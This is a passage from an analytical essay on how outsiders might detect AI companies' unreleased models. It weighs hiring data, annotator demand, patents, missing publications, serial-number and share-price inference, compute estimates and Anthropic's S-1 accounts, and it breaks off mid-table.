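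The formula also holds only for small changes, and only when nothing else is affecting demand. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. A company growing that fast would be hiring even without a secret model.

The mix of jobs is more informative than the total number. When demand grows, a company's need for junior and senior programmers rises in roughly the same proportion, so growth alone has little effect on the ratio between them. If the ratio changes, the company is probably doing the work differently or recruiting from a different pool of candidates.

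### Finding a technology in job adverts

Economists already use job adverts to track how technologies spread through the economy. For *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024) drew their search terms from the two-word phrases in about three million American patents. They dropped phrases in use before 1970 and kept the rest only if they appeared in heavily cited patents. They used the section titles of Wikipedia articles to help separate technologies from new problems, such as greenhouse gases. After also checking when patenting took off, they had 1,286 technologies, including machine learning and the smartphone. They then searched roughly 200 million online job adverts and found 51 million from 2010 to 2019 that mentioned at least one of these technologies.

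An advert might mention a technology only to make the employer sound modern, so the researchers checked 1,000 adverts by hand. In 80%, the technology was part of the job. The share rose to 91% when they ignored the first and last 50 words, where employers tend to describe themselves. The technologies common in job adverts were also largely those executives discussed with investors. The number of earnings calls mentioning a technology accounted for 57% of the variation in its job adverts.

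Kalyani and colleagues point out that job adverts describe open positions, which may differ from the jobs that firms fill, and don't show the jobs a technology destroys. A more basic problem for secret processes is that the search relies on phrases taken from patents. A method that a firm has never patented may have no public name, and the firm has no reason to use its private name in an advert. Searching for "artificial intelligence" doesn't help either when the employer is an AI company.

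Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, let the adverts supply the vocabulary. They scored each of about 15,000 skills by how often it appears together with AI:

score = adverts that ask for the skill and mention AI / all adverts that ask for the skill.

An advert counts as mentioning AI if its job title or listed skills include artificial intelligence or one of three main branches, such as machine learning. Each skill has a score for how closely it relates to AI. TensorFlow, a machine-learning tool, scores 0.9, and Microsoft Office scores 0.003. An advert's score is the average of its skills' scores, and an advert scoring above 0.1 counts as an AI job. An advert that asks for TensorFlow and seven skills scoring as low as Microsoft Office averages about 0.12, so it qualifies. Two more such skills would lower the average to 0.09,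 below the threshold.

The researchers then searched 535 million online CVs for the skills most closely tied to AI, to measure the share of each firm's staff working on AI. The CVs and the 180 million job adverts came from separate companies, and the two measures of firms' AI investment were highly correlated. Babina and colleagues also read large samples of the jobs and confirmed that firms hiring AI staff increased their research spending.

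CVs show people a firm actually employed, but people update them late, so the researchers used nothing after 2018 from data collected in July 2021. That delay of two and a half years is much longer than any release lag known so far.

Firms that invested more in AI between 2010 and 2018 grew faster. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of AI staff was associated with 19.5% more sales and 18.1% more employment. These firms also registered more trademarks and product patents, while their process patents, sales per worker and overall productivity did not change. Babina and colleagues conclude that AI helped mainly through new products. Their evidence against better processes is weaker than it looks, because patents and sales figures both tend to miss process innovations.

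### Open roles at the AI companies

In early March 2026, Epoch AI applied a simpler version of the method to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the companies' open roles by type of work.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
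| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Helping customers adopt AI (part of sales), a year earlier | 5% | 11% |
| Helping customers adopt AI, March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

The last row doesn't show that AI has taken over the research. The study gives no earlier figure for research, and a share can fall just because something else grows. OpenAI's 21 roles for designing its own chips made up 3% of its list, so it had about 700 open roles, about 50 of them in research. If sales openings double and research openings stay at 50, the research share drops even though the company wants as many researchers as before. The growth in sales openings also has a commercial explanation. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) relays a report that the company wants its staff to focus on raising short-term revenue.

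Job adverts are most useful when a company starts something that its present staff cannot do. OpenAI, for example, advertised chip roles and 15 roles for a consumer device, one of which describes a camera system for a battery-powered portable product. Anthropic, which was not designing its own chips, advertised no chip roles. A company doesn't have to recruit for new skills to use a better internal model, because the researchers who used the last one can use the next one too. Job adverts therefore reveal coming products much more readily than a hidden process like this.

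Some job adverts do concern training. Anthropic was recruiting people to build realistic simulated settings in which models practise long tasks, and OpenAI wanted researchers to work on training methods based on self-play and synthetic feedback. These adverts show what the companies were trying to teach their models in March, but not whether the training worked.

Counts of open roles are also noisy. Denain and Hutcheson warn that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and that a single advert could lead to ten hires or none. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page from an anonymous job tracker, listed 749 open roles at OpenAI on 21 August 2026. One of them, for a safety researcher, had been posted for more than three years, which suggests an ongoing call for applications rather than a specific vacancy.

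Differences in how trackers categorize jobs can also look like changes in hiring. *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, from another anonymous tracker, counted 60 hardware and chip roles at OpenAI in May, nearly triple the 21 chip roles Epoch AI counted in March. In that March count, Denain and Hutcheson listed the consumer device roles and seven robotics roles separately, and including them brings the total to 43. Much of the apparent jump probably comes from how the two counts sorted the same jobs.

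Epoch AI later used the method on six Chinese companies and could compare some of the results with published financial accounts. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) reports that most of Z.ai's sales and marketing adverts were for selling to businesses, while MiniMax's were mostly for marketing staff. This fits the accounts, which show that Z.ai earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue by running models on its customers' own equipment, and MiniMax earned about 70% from consumer products.

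The adverts were less informative about computing power. They showed that the companies still used Nvidia's chips and were trying Chinese ones, but Wu and colleagues could not tell how close the companies were to doing without Nvidia. This seriously limits the adverts' use in estimating a capability gap, which requires knowing the gap's size as well as its direction.

### Fewer juniors at Anthropic

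The most detailed evidence on how AI changes an AI company's workforce comes from Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior technical staff make up a shrinking share of the company's hires. By August 2026, agents directed by employees were working six hours for every hour employees worked. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, puts the ratio at 19 to one in the research organisation.

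Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes figures showing that since early 2025, juniors have fallen from 27% to 9% of new technical hires and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff. The company tripled in size over the same period. If its technical staff also tripled, say from 100 to 300, the number of juniors doubled from 21 to 42, so someone counting only juniors would have seen growth and missed their falling share.

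AI is a likely cause. 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese summary, reports that in an April survey about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. In The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark explains the preference for experience. He says experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, but Claude now does much of that work, so "the returns on intuition are much greater than before".

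Managers know why they turned down a request for another junior, so their answers are better evidence than the shares alone, but most did not report hiring fewer people because of AI. A company that has become rich and famous can also attract more experienced applicants, and one that has tripled in size needs people who can lead teams. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers question the study's motives and framing because Anthropic published it shortly before an expected stock market listing.

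The direction of the change was not obvious in advance either. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues found in *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* that firms investing in AI had tended to employ a larger share of juniors and fewer middle managers and senior staff. An outsider who relied on that result would have expected the opposite of what happened at Anthropic.

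Mythos Preview cannot have started the fall in Anthropic's adverts for juniors. The adverts had been falling particularly sharply since December 2025, and staff did not get the model until 24 February 2026. It may have contributed by the time the managers answered in April, but models that customers could also buy may explain why the fall began. Anyone who had sorted the adverts by seniority could have noticed the change months before Anthropic published its study. They would have been right to suspect AI, but would have had no good reason to suspect a secret model.

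### Watching the annotators

Another proposed signal is the demand for data annotators, the people AI companies pay to write and grade training material. If a model could set its own tasks, grade its own answers and learn from the results, its developer would need far fewer annotators. Those at outside firms might notice the loss of work even if the developer kept the model secret.

Such cuts have happened. Workers at Mercor, which supplies annotators to AI companies, described a pay cut of roughly 35% for generalists, and xAI dismissed many of its generalists and brought in specialists. These cuts are poor evidence of self-training, because replacing generalists with specialists suggests that the models still needed to learn from people, but from people with more expertise. The person who proposed the signal therefore puts more weight on cuts among experts.

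Even those would have several possible causes, as the proposer acknowledges. The AI company might be short of money, ordinary synthetic data might have become good enough, or expert annotation might have turned out not to help much. An outsider can check the first against the company's spending. The other two are harder to rule out, and the companies were already openly recruiting for work on synthetic training methods.

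A cut is also hard to connect to a particular company. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 human-data roles at xAI but no dedicated labelling roles at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind, and note that other companies tend to outsource this work or hire for it less visibly. A supplier may also lose a contract because its customer has switched to another supplier. If expert work fell at all the large suppliers at once while training budgets kept rising, that would suggest that training methods had changed somewhere in the industry, but it would not show how capable the resulting models were.

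### Departures and pay

When several senior people leave an AI company, outsiders often wonder what they saw there. *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, counts at least 11 senior departures from OpenAI between April and mid-July 2026. The head of safety systems was among those who left, and someone who heard only about that departure might have suspected that OpenAI had an alarming new model.

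Many of the departures on the list have more ordinary explanations. OpenAI had closed or cut back side projects such as video generation and AI for science, and the people in charge of both left. Fidji Simo, the executive responsible for products, stepped down because of ill health. Three managers of the company's Stargate data-centre project went to Meta. The article attributes the departures mostly to OpenAI's turn towards business customers.

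Short tenure is just as easy to misread, because it can reflect fast hiring rather than high turnover. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that the median employee has been at Anthropic for about nine months. Growth alone is enough to explain that figure. If a workforce triples every year at a steady rate and nobody leaves, half the staff will have joined within the last ln 2 / ln 3 = 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months.

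A steady loss of leading researchers to competitors might be weak evidence against a large secret lead, because employees who own shares and know their company is far ahead have a good reason to stay. The strength of this evidence is hard to judge from outside, since a competitor can offer enough money to outweigh that reason.

Pay is similarly ambiguous. Kabir's figures work out at $107,000 per Anthropic employee per month, or nearly $1.3 million a year. If AI multiplies what an experienced researcher can do, companies should be willing to pay more for one. But they would also pay more if a rival were trying to poach their staff, and if the figures include share awards, they may rise with the company's valuation. The shift away from juniors also raises the average. If a junior costs half as much as anyone else, reducing juniors from 21% to 14% of staff raises average pay by about 4%, even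 if nobody gets a raise.

The pay gap between junior and senior roles would be a better measure, and outsiders can track it when job adverts include salary ranges. It is much less affected by the company's overall wealth, just as the ratio of junior to senior jobs is much less affected by its growth.

### What would be hard to explain away

Total headcount, the research share of open roles, single departures and average pay all move for so many ordinary reasons that they are close to noise. A change in the mix of research staff is better evidence, provided there are enough adverts to measure it. Suppose an outsider compares 50 technical adverts from before a suspected change with 50 from after it. A fall in the junior share from p₁ to p₂ has a standard error of

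√(p₁(1 − p₁)/50 + p₂(1 − p₂)/50).

For a fall from 27% to 9%, this is about 7.5 points, so the 18-point drop would stand out. A fall from 27% to 20% would not, and detecting it would take about 290 adverts on each side.

To link such a change to a hidden model, the outsider must also compare the company with others. Everyone can use a public model, so if one reduces Anthropic's need for junior programmers, similar firms that use it heavily should soon cut back too. If one company's mix changes first, and the others follow a few months after it releases a new model, its staff were probably using that model before the release. The delay between the two changes would give a rough estimate of the release lag. The full pattern is visible only after the release, but a change at one company alone would already justify asking questions.

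The seniority of the missing jobs also matters. Public models can already do a good deal of junior work, so a shortage of junior openings is weak evidence about secret ones. In 2026 Anthropic was still looking for more experienced people because it valued their judgement. If a company stopped recruiting experienced researchers while its spending on research chips kept climbing and its competitors kept hiring them, neither a shortage of money or chips nor a public model would explain the change well. This would be the strongest evidence staffing could provide, although a merger of research teams or a decision to stay small could produce the same pattern.

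## What do patents, publications and silence reveal?

Patents and papers describe what a company's researchers have found, but the company decides what to patent and publish. A drop in either can therefore mean that the company has discovered less or that it is hiding more.

### What a patent count measures

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time, and in return the owner has to describe the invention in public. Griliches (1990), in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, sets out how patents relate to what economists would like to measure. Let K be the valuable knowledge a firm gains in a year, which nobody can observe, R its research effort and P its patents. In the simplest version,

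K = R + u and P = aK + v,

where u stands for luck and efficiency in research, a is the number of patents per unit of knowledge, and v covers everything else that affects patenting. An outsider can work back from P to K if a is stable and v is small.

In the studies Griliches reviews, differences in research spending typically account for about 90% of the variation in patents between firms, but only about 30% of the variation within a firm from year to year. Patent counts are therefore a good guide to which firms do a lot of research, but a much worse guide to when a firm has had an unusually good year, which is what someone looking for a hidden improvement needs to know.

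The model also assumes that firms patent a random fraction of what they learn, which isn't true of a firm that chooses what to hide. If a company becomes more secretive and goes from patenting 20 of its 100 inventions one year to 20 of 200 the next, its patent count stays the same even though it invented twice as much.

This problem is worst for processes because, as Ganglmair and Reimers point out, a process patent reveals more than a product patent and is harder to enforce. To enforce a patent on a training method, an AI company would have to find out what its competitors were running in their own data centres.

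Patents also reach the public late. Firms tend to apply early in a research project, according to Griliches, but patent offices normally publish applications only 18 months after filing. An applicant who files only in the United States can ask the office to keep the application secret until it grants the patent. If the office doesn't grant the patent, the application stays secret.

### How much goes unpatented

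In 1986 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a survey of about 100 American manufacturers. Hall and colleagues report that in the five industries where patents mattered most, such as pharmaceuticals and chemicals, firms patented 84% of their patentable inventions. Firms in the other industries patented 66%, even though they said patents hardly affected what they developed.

Those figures are probably near the top of the range, because Mansfield asked mainly large, established firms and counted only inventions that qualified for a patent. A European survey from the early 1990s found a patenting rate of 36% for product innovations and 25% for process innovations. In Britain, only about 4% of the firms that do research and report an innovation apply for a patent. A 2008 survey of American start-ups found that software firms largely avoided patenting. They thought enforcing a patent would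 cost too much and competitors could easily get around it.

Moser (2012), in *Patent Laws and Innovation*, counts inventions using the exhibit catalogues of nineteenth-century world's fairs, which do not depend on patents or on managers' memories. Researchers can check each exhibit against patent records. At the Crystal Palace exhibition in London in 1851, 11% of British exhibits and 15% of American exhibits had patents, although official fees were about $37,000 in Britain and $618 in the United States (in 2000 dollars). High fees evidently do not explain why most inventors did not patent their inventions.

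The type of technology made a larger difference. British exhibitors had patents on 20% of their manufacturing machinery but on fewer than 5% of their chemicals. A competitor could take a machine apart to see how it worked, but chemists in 1851 could not work out how a dye was made by examining it. When chemical analysis improved later in the century, chemical inventors turned to patents. Today's AI models, like the dyes of 1851, are hard to reverse-engineer.

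Moser also found patents on 15% of the British exhibits that won prizes, slightly more than the 11% among exhibits in general. This counts a little against Anton and Yao's prediction that firms keep their largest improvements secret. However, inventors chose what to exhibit, and a manufacturer with a valuable secret process had no reason to bring it to London. The catalogues therefore contain little evidence about the best-hidden processes, and the share of exhibits with patents may be higher than the share of all inventions with patents.

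### Looking for processes in the text of patents

Some economists have tried to identify process innovations among the patents that firms do take out. They use the patents' claims, each of which defines in a single sentence what the patent protects. A claim opens with a preamble, such as "A method of manufacturing a vehicle" in one of Ford's patents, followed by a body that lists steps or parts.

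Ganglmair, Robinson and Seeligson (2022), in *The Rise of Process Claims*, wrote a program that classifies a patent claim from its preamble and body together. They tested it on nearly 10,000 claims that people had sorted by hand, and it was right 98.3% of the time. Looking for the word "method" or "process" anywhere in the claim was right 90.7% of the time. By their measure, process claims rose from under 10% of claims in 1920 to more than 30% in 2020.

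Bena and Simintzi (2022), in *Machines could not compete with Chinese labor*, tested whether firms do less research on saving labour when labour becomes cheaper. They used preambles to calculate the share of process claims in each firm's patents. In November 1999 China agreed to lift many restrictions on American companies operating there. Bena and Simintzi compared firms that already had a Chinese subsidiary with firms that had subsidiaries in other low-wage countries. After the agreement, the process share at the firms in China fell by 3.6 percentage points relative to the others, about 12% of the median share. The fall was larger where Chinese wages made up more of a firm's production costs.

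The share of process claims moved in the direction theory predicts when the incentive changed, which is some evidence that these claims reflect research on cheaper production. Bena and Simintzi also found no support for the possibility that firms had just switched from patents to secrecy.

Davison (2023), in *Measuring Product and Process Innovation from 1980-2015*, objects that patent lawyers and economists mean different things by "process". The chipmaker Micron patented an apparatus for heating and cooling chips during production. Lawyers call it a product because it is a machine, although Micron used it in manufacturing rather than selling it. Another Micron patent claims a method of operating part of an amplifier. Lawyers call that a process, but it describes how to use something that Micron sells.

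Davison classified about 40,000 claims by hand according to what the firm sells, then trained a program to classify the rest with about 85% accuracy. By this measure, the process share at listed American manufacturers fell from 26.3% in 1980 to 11.7% in 2015, while the legal measures show a substantial rise over the same years. A program that recognises the legal category with 98.3% accuracy can therefore still get the direction of the economic trend wrong.

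Davison's measure is closer to what an outsider would want, but even a perfect measure would cover only the processes that firms patent. A falling share of process patents could mean that firms developed fewer processes or that they kept more of them secret. The stronger trade-secret laws of the period are unlikely to be the main cause of the decline. Davison (2026), in *Product and Process Innovation in the U.S. from 1980-2015*, attributes much of the decline after 2000 to patents on semiconductors and circuits, where those laws made little difference.

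The classification would be even harder for software, because claims to "a method of training a model" and "a method of answering a user's question" are both worded like processes, but only the training method stays inside the company.

### What AI companies patent

Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) lists 682 American AI patent applications in 2025 for Samsung, 671 for Google, 585 for Microsoft and 27 for OpenAI. Samsung's first place shows how little these numbers have to do with who has the best hidden model. Most of the applications probably date from 2023 and 2024 anyway, because of the 18-month delay.

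OpenAI's patents mostly cover what customers can already see. According to PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), the company patents products, not model architecture, pretraining or alignment methods. IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) noted that OpenAI had paid to speed up its applications and had received some patents within nine or ten months. IPKat suspected that the company wanted patents to enforce or to use as leverage in licensing talks. Neither purpose requires OpenAI to patent its most important methods.

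The patent figures for Anthropic are small and unreliable. GreyB, a patent-research firm, lists eight applications from 2024 and one from 2025, and warns that recent years are incomplete. It also describes a burst of filings before Anthropic was founded in 2021. Either Anthropic bought those patents or GreyB has assigned them to the wrong company. Lumenci's *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis* counts 61 patents, mainly in networking, software and computer systems, which would fit a portfolio that came partly from someone else.

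Google patents more of its basic research, but it has sometimes published that research before its patent applications became public. In May 2017 it filed for a patent on the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. Its researchers described the design in a public paper the following month, but the patent office didn't publish the application until November 2018. Anyone relying on patents alone would have learned of the design 17 months after the paper came out.

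Patent applications would also have been published too late to reveal the hidden models we now know about. If OpenAI had applied for a patent on the day it finished training GPT-4, in August 2022, the application would normally have become public in February 2024, eleven months after the model went on sale. Even a patent granted within nine months would have appeared two months after the release. For Claude Mythos Preview, an application filed on the first day of internal use would appear in August 2027, more than a year after customers got a comparable model.

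A company may invent a training method long before it has a model that uses it, so a patent application filed in 2021 could have been published while OpenAI had GPT-4 but had not released it. The application would have shown that OpenAI had the idea, but not whether it had trained a model that way or how good the model was.

### The physicist who noticed missing papers

At least once, an outsider has correctly inferred a secret weapons program from missing publications. In 1940 two Soviet physicists, Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak, reported in the American journal *Physical Review* that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. Early in 1942 Flyorov, then serving in the air force at Voronezh, went to the university library to see how physicists abroad had responded. He found no responses, and he saw that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission.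 He concluded that the United States was secretly working on an atomic bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

The inference was a good one because physicists had been publishing so much about fission. A review article from January 1940 covered nearly 100 papers on the subject, only about a year after its discovery. Interest in such an active subject does not normally vanish within two years. The one serious alternative explanation was that physicists had moved to other war work, such as radar, and many of them had.

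The missing papers could not show how far the Americans had got. American physicists began withholding papers in 1940, chiefly to keep them from Germany, while their government was still spending very little on uranium. Someone who noticed the gap at the end of that year would have been right to suspect secrecy, but there was not yet a large bomb project. Soviet intelligence had better information by the time Flyorov wrote. In the autumn of 1941 it obtained a British committee's findings, which included estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need and how long one would take to build.

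### How much a missing paper counts

Silence is informative only to the degree that somebody would have published if there were no secret. Suppose that a group without a secret project publishes λ relevant papers in a given period on average, and that the papers appear independently of one another. The chance of seeing none is then e^(−λ). If a secret project would stop publication completely, a silent period multiplies the odds that there is one by

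1 / e^(−λ) = e^λ.

| Papers expected without a secret (λ) | Chance of silence anyway | Silence multiplies the odds of a secret by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 0.7 | 50% | 2 |
| 3 | 5% | 20 |

If an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance of a secret project (odds of 1 to 4) and would normally expect three papers, seeing none raises the probability to about 83% (5 to 1). If they would normally expect only 0.1 papers, seeing none raises it to about 22%.

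These factors are upper limits, because a company can hide one project and keep publishing on related ones. If it would still publish at half its usual rate, three missing papers multiply the odds by only about 4.5 (e^1.5). The papers are also not independent, because a war, a reorganisation or a new publication policy can stop all of them at once.

### When secrecy is routine

AI companies began restricting what they publish before most of the unreleased models in question existed. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data. The company's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months before publication.

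λ is therefore now close to zero for papers on how a company trains its best models, so outsiders can learn almost nothing from the absence of such papers. An analyst who took every undisclosed training method as a sign of a breakthrough would have warned of one for nearly every major model since GPT-4, including those that companies released as soon as they were ready.

A fixed embargo also delays any silence that might be informative. If a company holds every paper for six months, its earlier work keeps appearing for six months after a secret project begins. Under such a rule, outsiders would have had about one month to notice a gap in publications before GPT-4's release, and Mythos Preview's successor would have gone on sale before the gap began.

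OpenAI kept publishing while it held GPT-4 unreleased, between August 2022 and March 2023. It published research on speech recognition and on generating three-dimensional shapes, and it launched ChatGPT. With Mythos Preview, outsiders would have had only six weeks of silence to interpret. Even if Anthropic normally published a relevant paper every two months, about half of all six-week periods would have had none, so silence could at most have doubled the odds that it was holding an unreleased model.

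The companies' publications were more useful. When reports of Q* appeared in November 2023, outsiders pointed to a paper OpenAI had released that May on rewarding a model for each correct step in a mathematical argument. The paper suggested what kind of method OpenAI was pursuing, but not how well it worked.

Outsiders could use the mathematical results that companies announced in autumn 2026 to infer what else their models can do. A model that can settle hundreds of open problems in mathematics should also have some success with the theory of machine learning. If a company published many mathematical results but none on how to train models better, it would be more likely that the company was keeping such results secret than that it had failed to find any. That would suggest that the company had useful methods, but outsiders still wouldn't know how valuable they were.

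Silence can also become informative again when a company publishes on a regular schedule. OpenAI published figures on how much AI speeds up its research in September and November 2026. If it continued until readers were 95% sure that the next figures would appear, their absence could multiply the odds that the company was keeping a secret by up to 20. A secret would still have to explain the absence better than ordinary reasons, such as lawyers asking the company to say less before a stock market listing.

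## What do chips, company accounts and share prices reveal?

Even if a company stops publishing papers, it still needs chips, electricity and money to train a model, and its suppliers, neighbours and investors all see some of these. Twice in the mid-twentieth century, outsiders used this kind of evidence to work out something important about a secret programme.

### The numbers on German tanks

*An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how analysts at the American embassy in London began studying the markings on captured German equipment in early 1943. German manufacturers numbered many of their products in sequence, so the numbers on a few captured tanks could help estimate how many tanks existed.

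Suppose that a factory numbers its tanks from 1 to N, and an army captures k of them at random. Let m be the highest number among them. On average m is k(N + 1)/(k + 1), somewhat below the true total. Solving for N gives the estimate

N ≈ m(1 + 1/k) − 1,

which is the standard formula in *The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (2024). If the army has captured four tanks and the highest number is 60, the estimate is 60 × 1.25 − 1 = 74. Below 60 there are 56 numbers that nobody has captured, an average of 14 for each captured tank, and the formula adds one more gap of that size at the top. If there really are 74 tanks, estimates from four captured tanks will have a standard deviation of about 15. With 20 captured tanks, it falls to about 3.

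The real numbers were harder to use because manufacturers numbered tanks in blocks of 100 and did not always fill a block, so the analysts had to estimate how many numbers had been skipped. They checked their results against the numbers on engines, and later on gearboxes, which ran without gaps. After the war, Ruggles and Brodie compared the estimates with German records and with what American and British intelligence agencies had jointly estimated in August 1942.

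| Month | Serial-number estimate of monthly tank production | Intelligence agencies' estimate | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The agencies' estimates were 4.5 to 8 times the true figure, while the worst of the three serial-number estimates was 39% too high. Spies and prisoners had supplied so many contradictory reports that analysts could find support for almost any figure and ended up choosing whatever seemed reasonable to them.

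The markings were hard to fake because the German army needed them to trace faults and order spare parts. Random numbers would have confused German mechanics as well as Allied analysts. After 1940 manufacturers replaced their names with secret codes, but not always carefully. Krupp's works at Magdeburg filed its name off the old nameplates and stamped the code on them, but the plates were still easy to recognise.

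In early 1944, when the Western Allies had examined only two Panther tanks, their analysts estimated Panther production from the wheels. Each rubber tyre carried the number of its mould. They worked out how many moulds the factories had, asked British manufacturers how many tyres a mould could produce, and concluded that Germany could be making 270 Panthers a month. Germany actually made 276 in February.

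That was an estimate of capacity, and it was right because the factories were working close to capacity. The same reasoning failed for the V-1 flying bomb. From the numbers on its parts, analysts estimated that Germany had made 18,000 in June and July 1944, but it had probably completed no more than 6,000 because it had run short of sheet metal for the final assembly. The first estimate for the V-2 rocket, a minimum of 670, was too low, since Germany had already built 1,900. Many of the uncounted rockets were test rockets numbered in a separate series, and analysts could not recover their parts because Germany never fired them at England or Belgium.

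### Lithium and the hydrogen bomb

In the 1950s the economist Armen Alchian worked at RAND, a research institute that advised the American military. His colleagues knew which metal went into the new hydrogen bomb but would not tell him. *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014) quotes his later accounts of how he worked it out. He looked up the makers of lithium, beryllium, thorium and other candidates in a government yearbook and asked a stockbroker for their share prices. Most had barely moved, but as Alchian remembered it, the Lithium Corporation of America's had risen from $2 or $3 to about $13 within a few months. He circulated a memo on his finding, and within days the head of RAND ordered it withdrawn.

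No copy of the original study survives, so Newhard repeated it with daily prices from 1953 and 1954. The United States first tested a lithium-fuelled bomb on 1 March 1954. Three weeks later Lithium Corporation's shares were up 48%, and they finished the month up 28%, compared with 2.3% for the Dow Jones index. Over the year they gained 461%. Newhard found no commercial news about lithium that could easily explain so large a rise.

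The government could have fooled Alchian only by buying enough shares in, say, a beryllium company to push up their price. Lithium Corporation was also specialised enough for a military order to affect its value. Newhard left DuPont, Monsanto and Westinghouse out of the study because they were so large and varied that their business in radioactive metals would hardly have affected their share prices.

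Alchian's account makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it was. He remembered the whole rise as coming before the test, but in Newhard's data only part of it did, mostly in the two months before the test. *Popular Science* had already suggested in 1952 that lithium might go into the bomb, so investors could have guessed this without a leak. Alchian was also choosing among only four metals, so a random pick would have been right a quarter of the time.

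### From buildings to calculations

Outsiders have no serial numbers from which to work out how many models a company has trained, so they count its equipment instead. Epoch AI estimates the number of AI chips mainly from chipmakers' sales, and tracks the largest data centres through satellite images, building permits and company announcements. Cooling equipment is especially useful because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the machines that remove it usually stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph them. To fake a large data centre, a company would have to build most of one. At the start of 2026 Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit.

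An outsider can convert a site's power supply into training compute with

compute = (P / w) × f × u × t,

where P is the power, w the power needed per chip (including cooling), f the chip's top speed, u the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice, and t the time. Take a site with one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the cooling and other equipment, so the site can run about 700,000 of them. Each can do about 10^15 calculations a second. At 40% of that speed, the site would do about 2 × 10^27 calculations in 90 days, around 100 times what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. If the outsider's figures for w, f and u are each uncertain by 20%, independently, the result is uncertain by about 35%.

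A gigawatt of power, like the tyre moulds, shows what a company could do. Estimating that capacity from chips that have no electricity, or from a finished building that has no chips, would repeat the mistake made with the V-1.

It can also be hard to tell who is using a set of chips. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic signed deals with Elon Musk's SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, on Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Anyone who assumed that SpaceX was using those chips itself would have credited Anthropic's computing power to a rival. Anthropic also rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and has written software that moves its work between four families of chips. An outsider who identifies a building full of Amazon's chips still doesn't know whether they are being used to answer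 customers' questions or to train the next model.

### What is left after the subtraction

To find out how much computing goes into hidden work, an analyst can draw up a balance:

hidden compute = total compute − customer use − known training.

This estimate is also a residual, so its relative error can be much larger than those of the figures used to calculate it. Suppose that a company has 100 units of compute, give or take 20, and that customers and known training runs use 60, give or take 15. The difference is 40. If the errors are independent, its uncertainty is √(20² + 15²), or 25. Two estimates with errors of 20% and 25% have therefore produced one with an error of about 60%. At two standard errors, the hidden compute could be anything from less than zero to 90 units.

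The errors may partly cancel, because an analyst who overestimates the speed of the company's chips will overestimate both the total and the customers' share. If the correlation between the two errors is 0.5, the uncertainty falls from 25 to 18, which is still nearly half of the answer.

Even an exact balance would need careful reading, because companies use a lot of compute on work that never reaches the public. In the best public breakdown, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and training and about $2 billion to running models for users. Only a minority of the $5 billion went into the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest paid for experiments, training data, abandoned runs and models that were not yet on sale. An analyst who subtracted customer use and known training would therefore have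 found a large amount of hidden compute whether or not OpenAI had an exceptional model in reserve.

The 2024 proportions are probably out of date, since both OpenAI and Anthropic have far more paying customers now. A sudden change in the proportions would be more informative than the proportions themselves, provided the analyst made the same errors before and after.

### Anthropic's accounts

Before an American company first sells shares to the public, it must file a registration statement, known as an S-1, that contains its accounts and describes its risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, and an amendment a week later added unaudited results for the third quarter. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) gives the revenue, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and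 Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the compute cost for the first half of the year. Together with Forlini's second-quarter figure, these allow a rough comparison.

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.41 |
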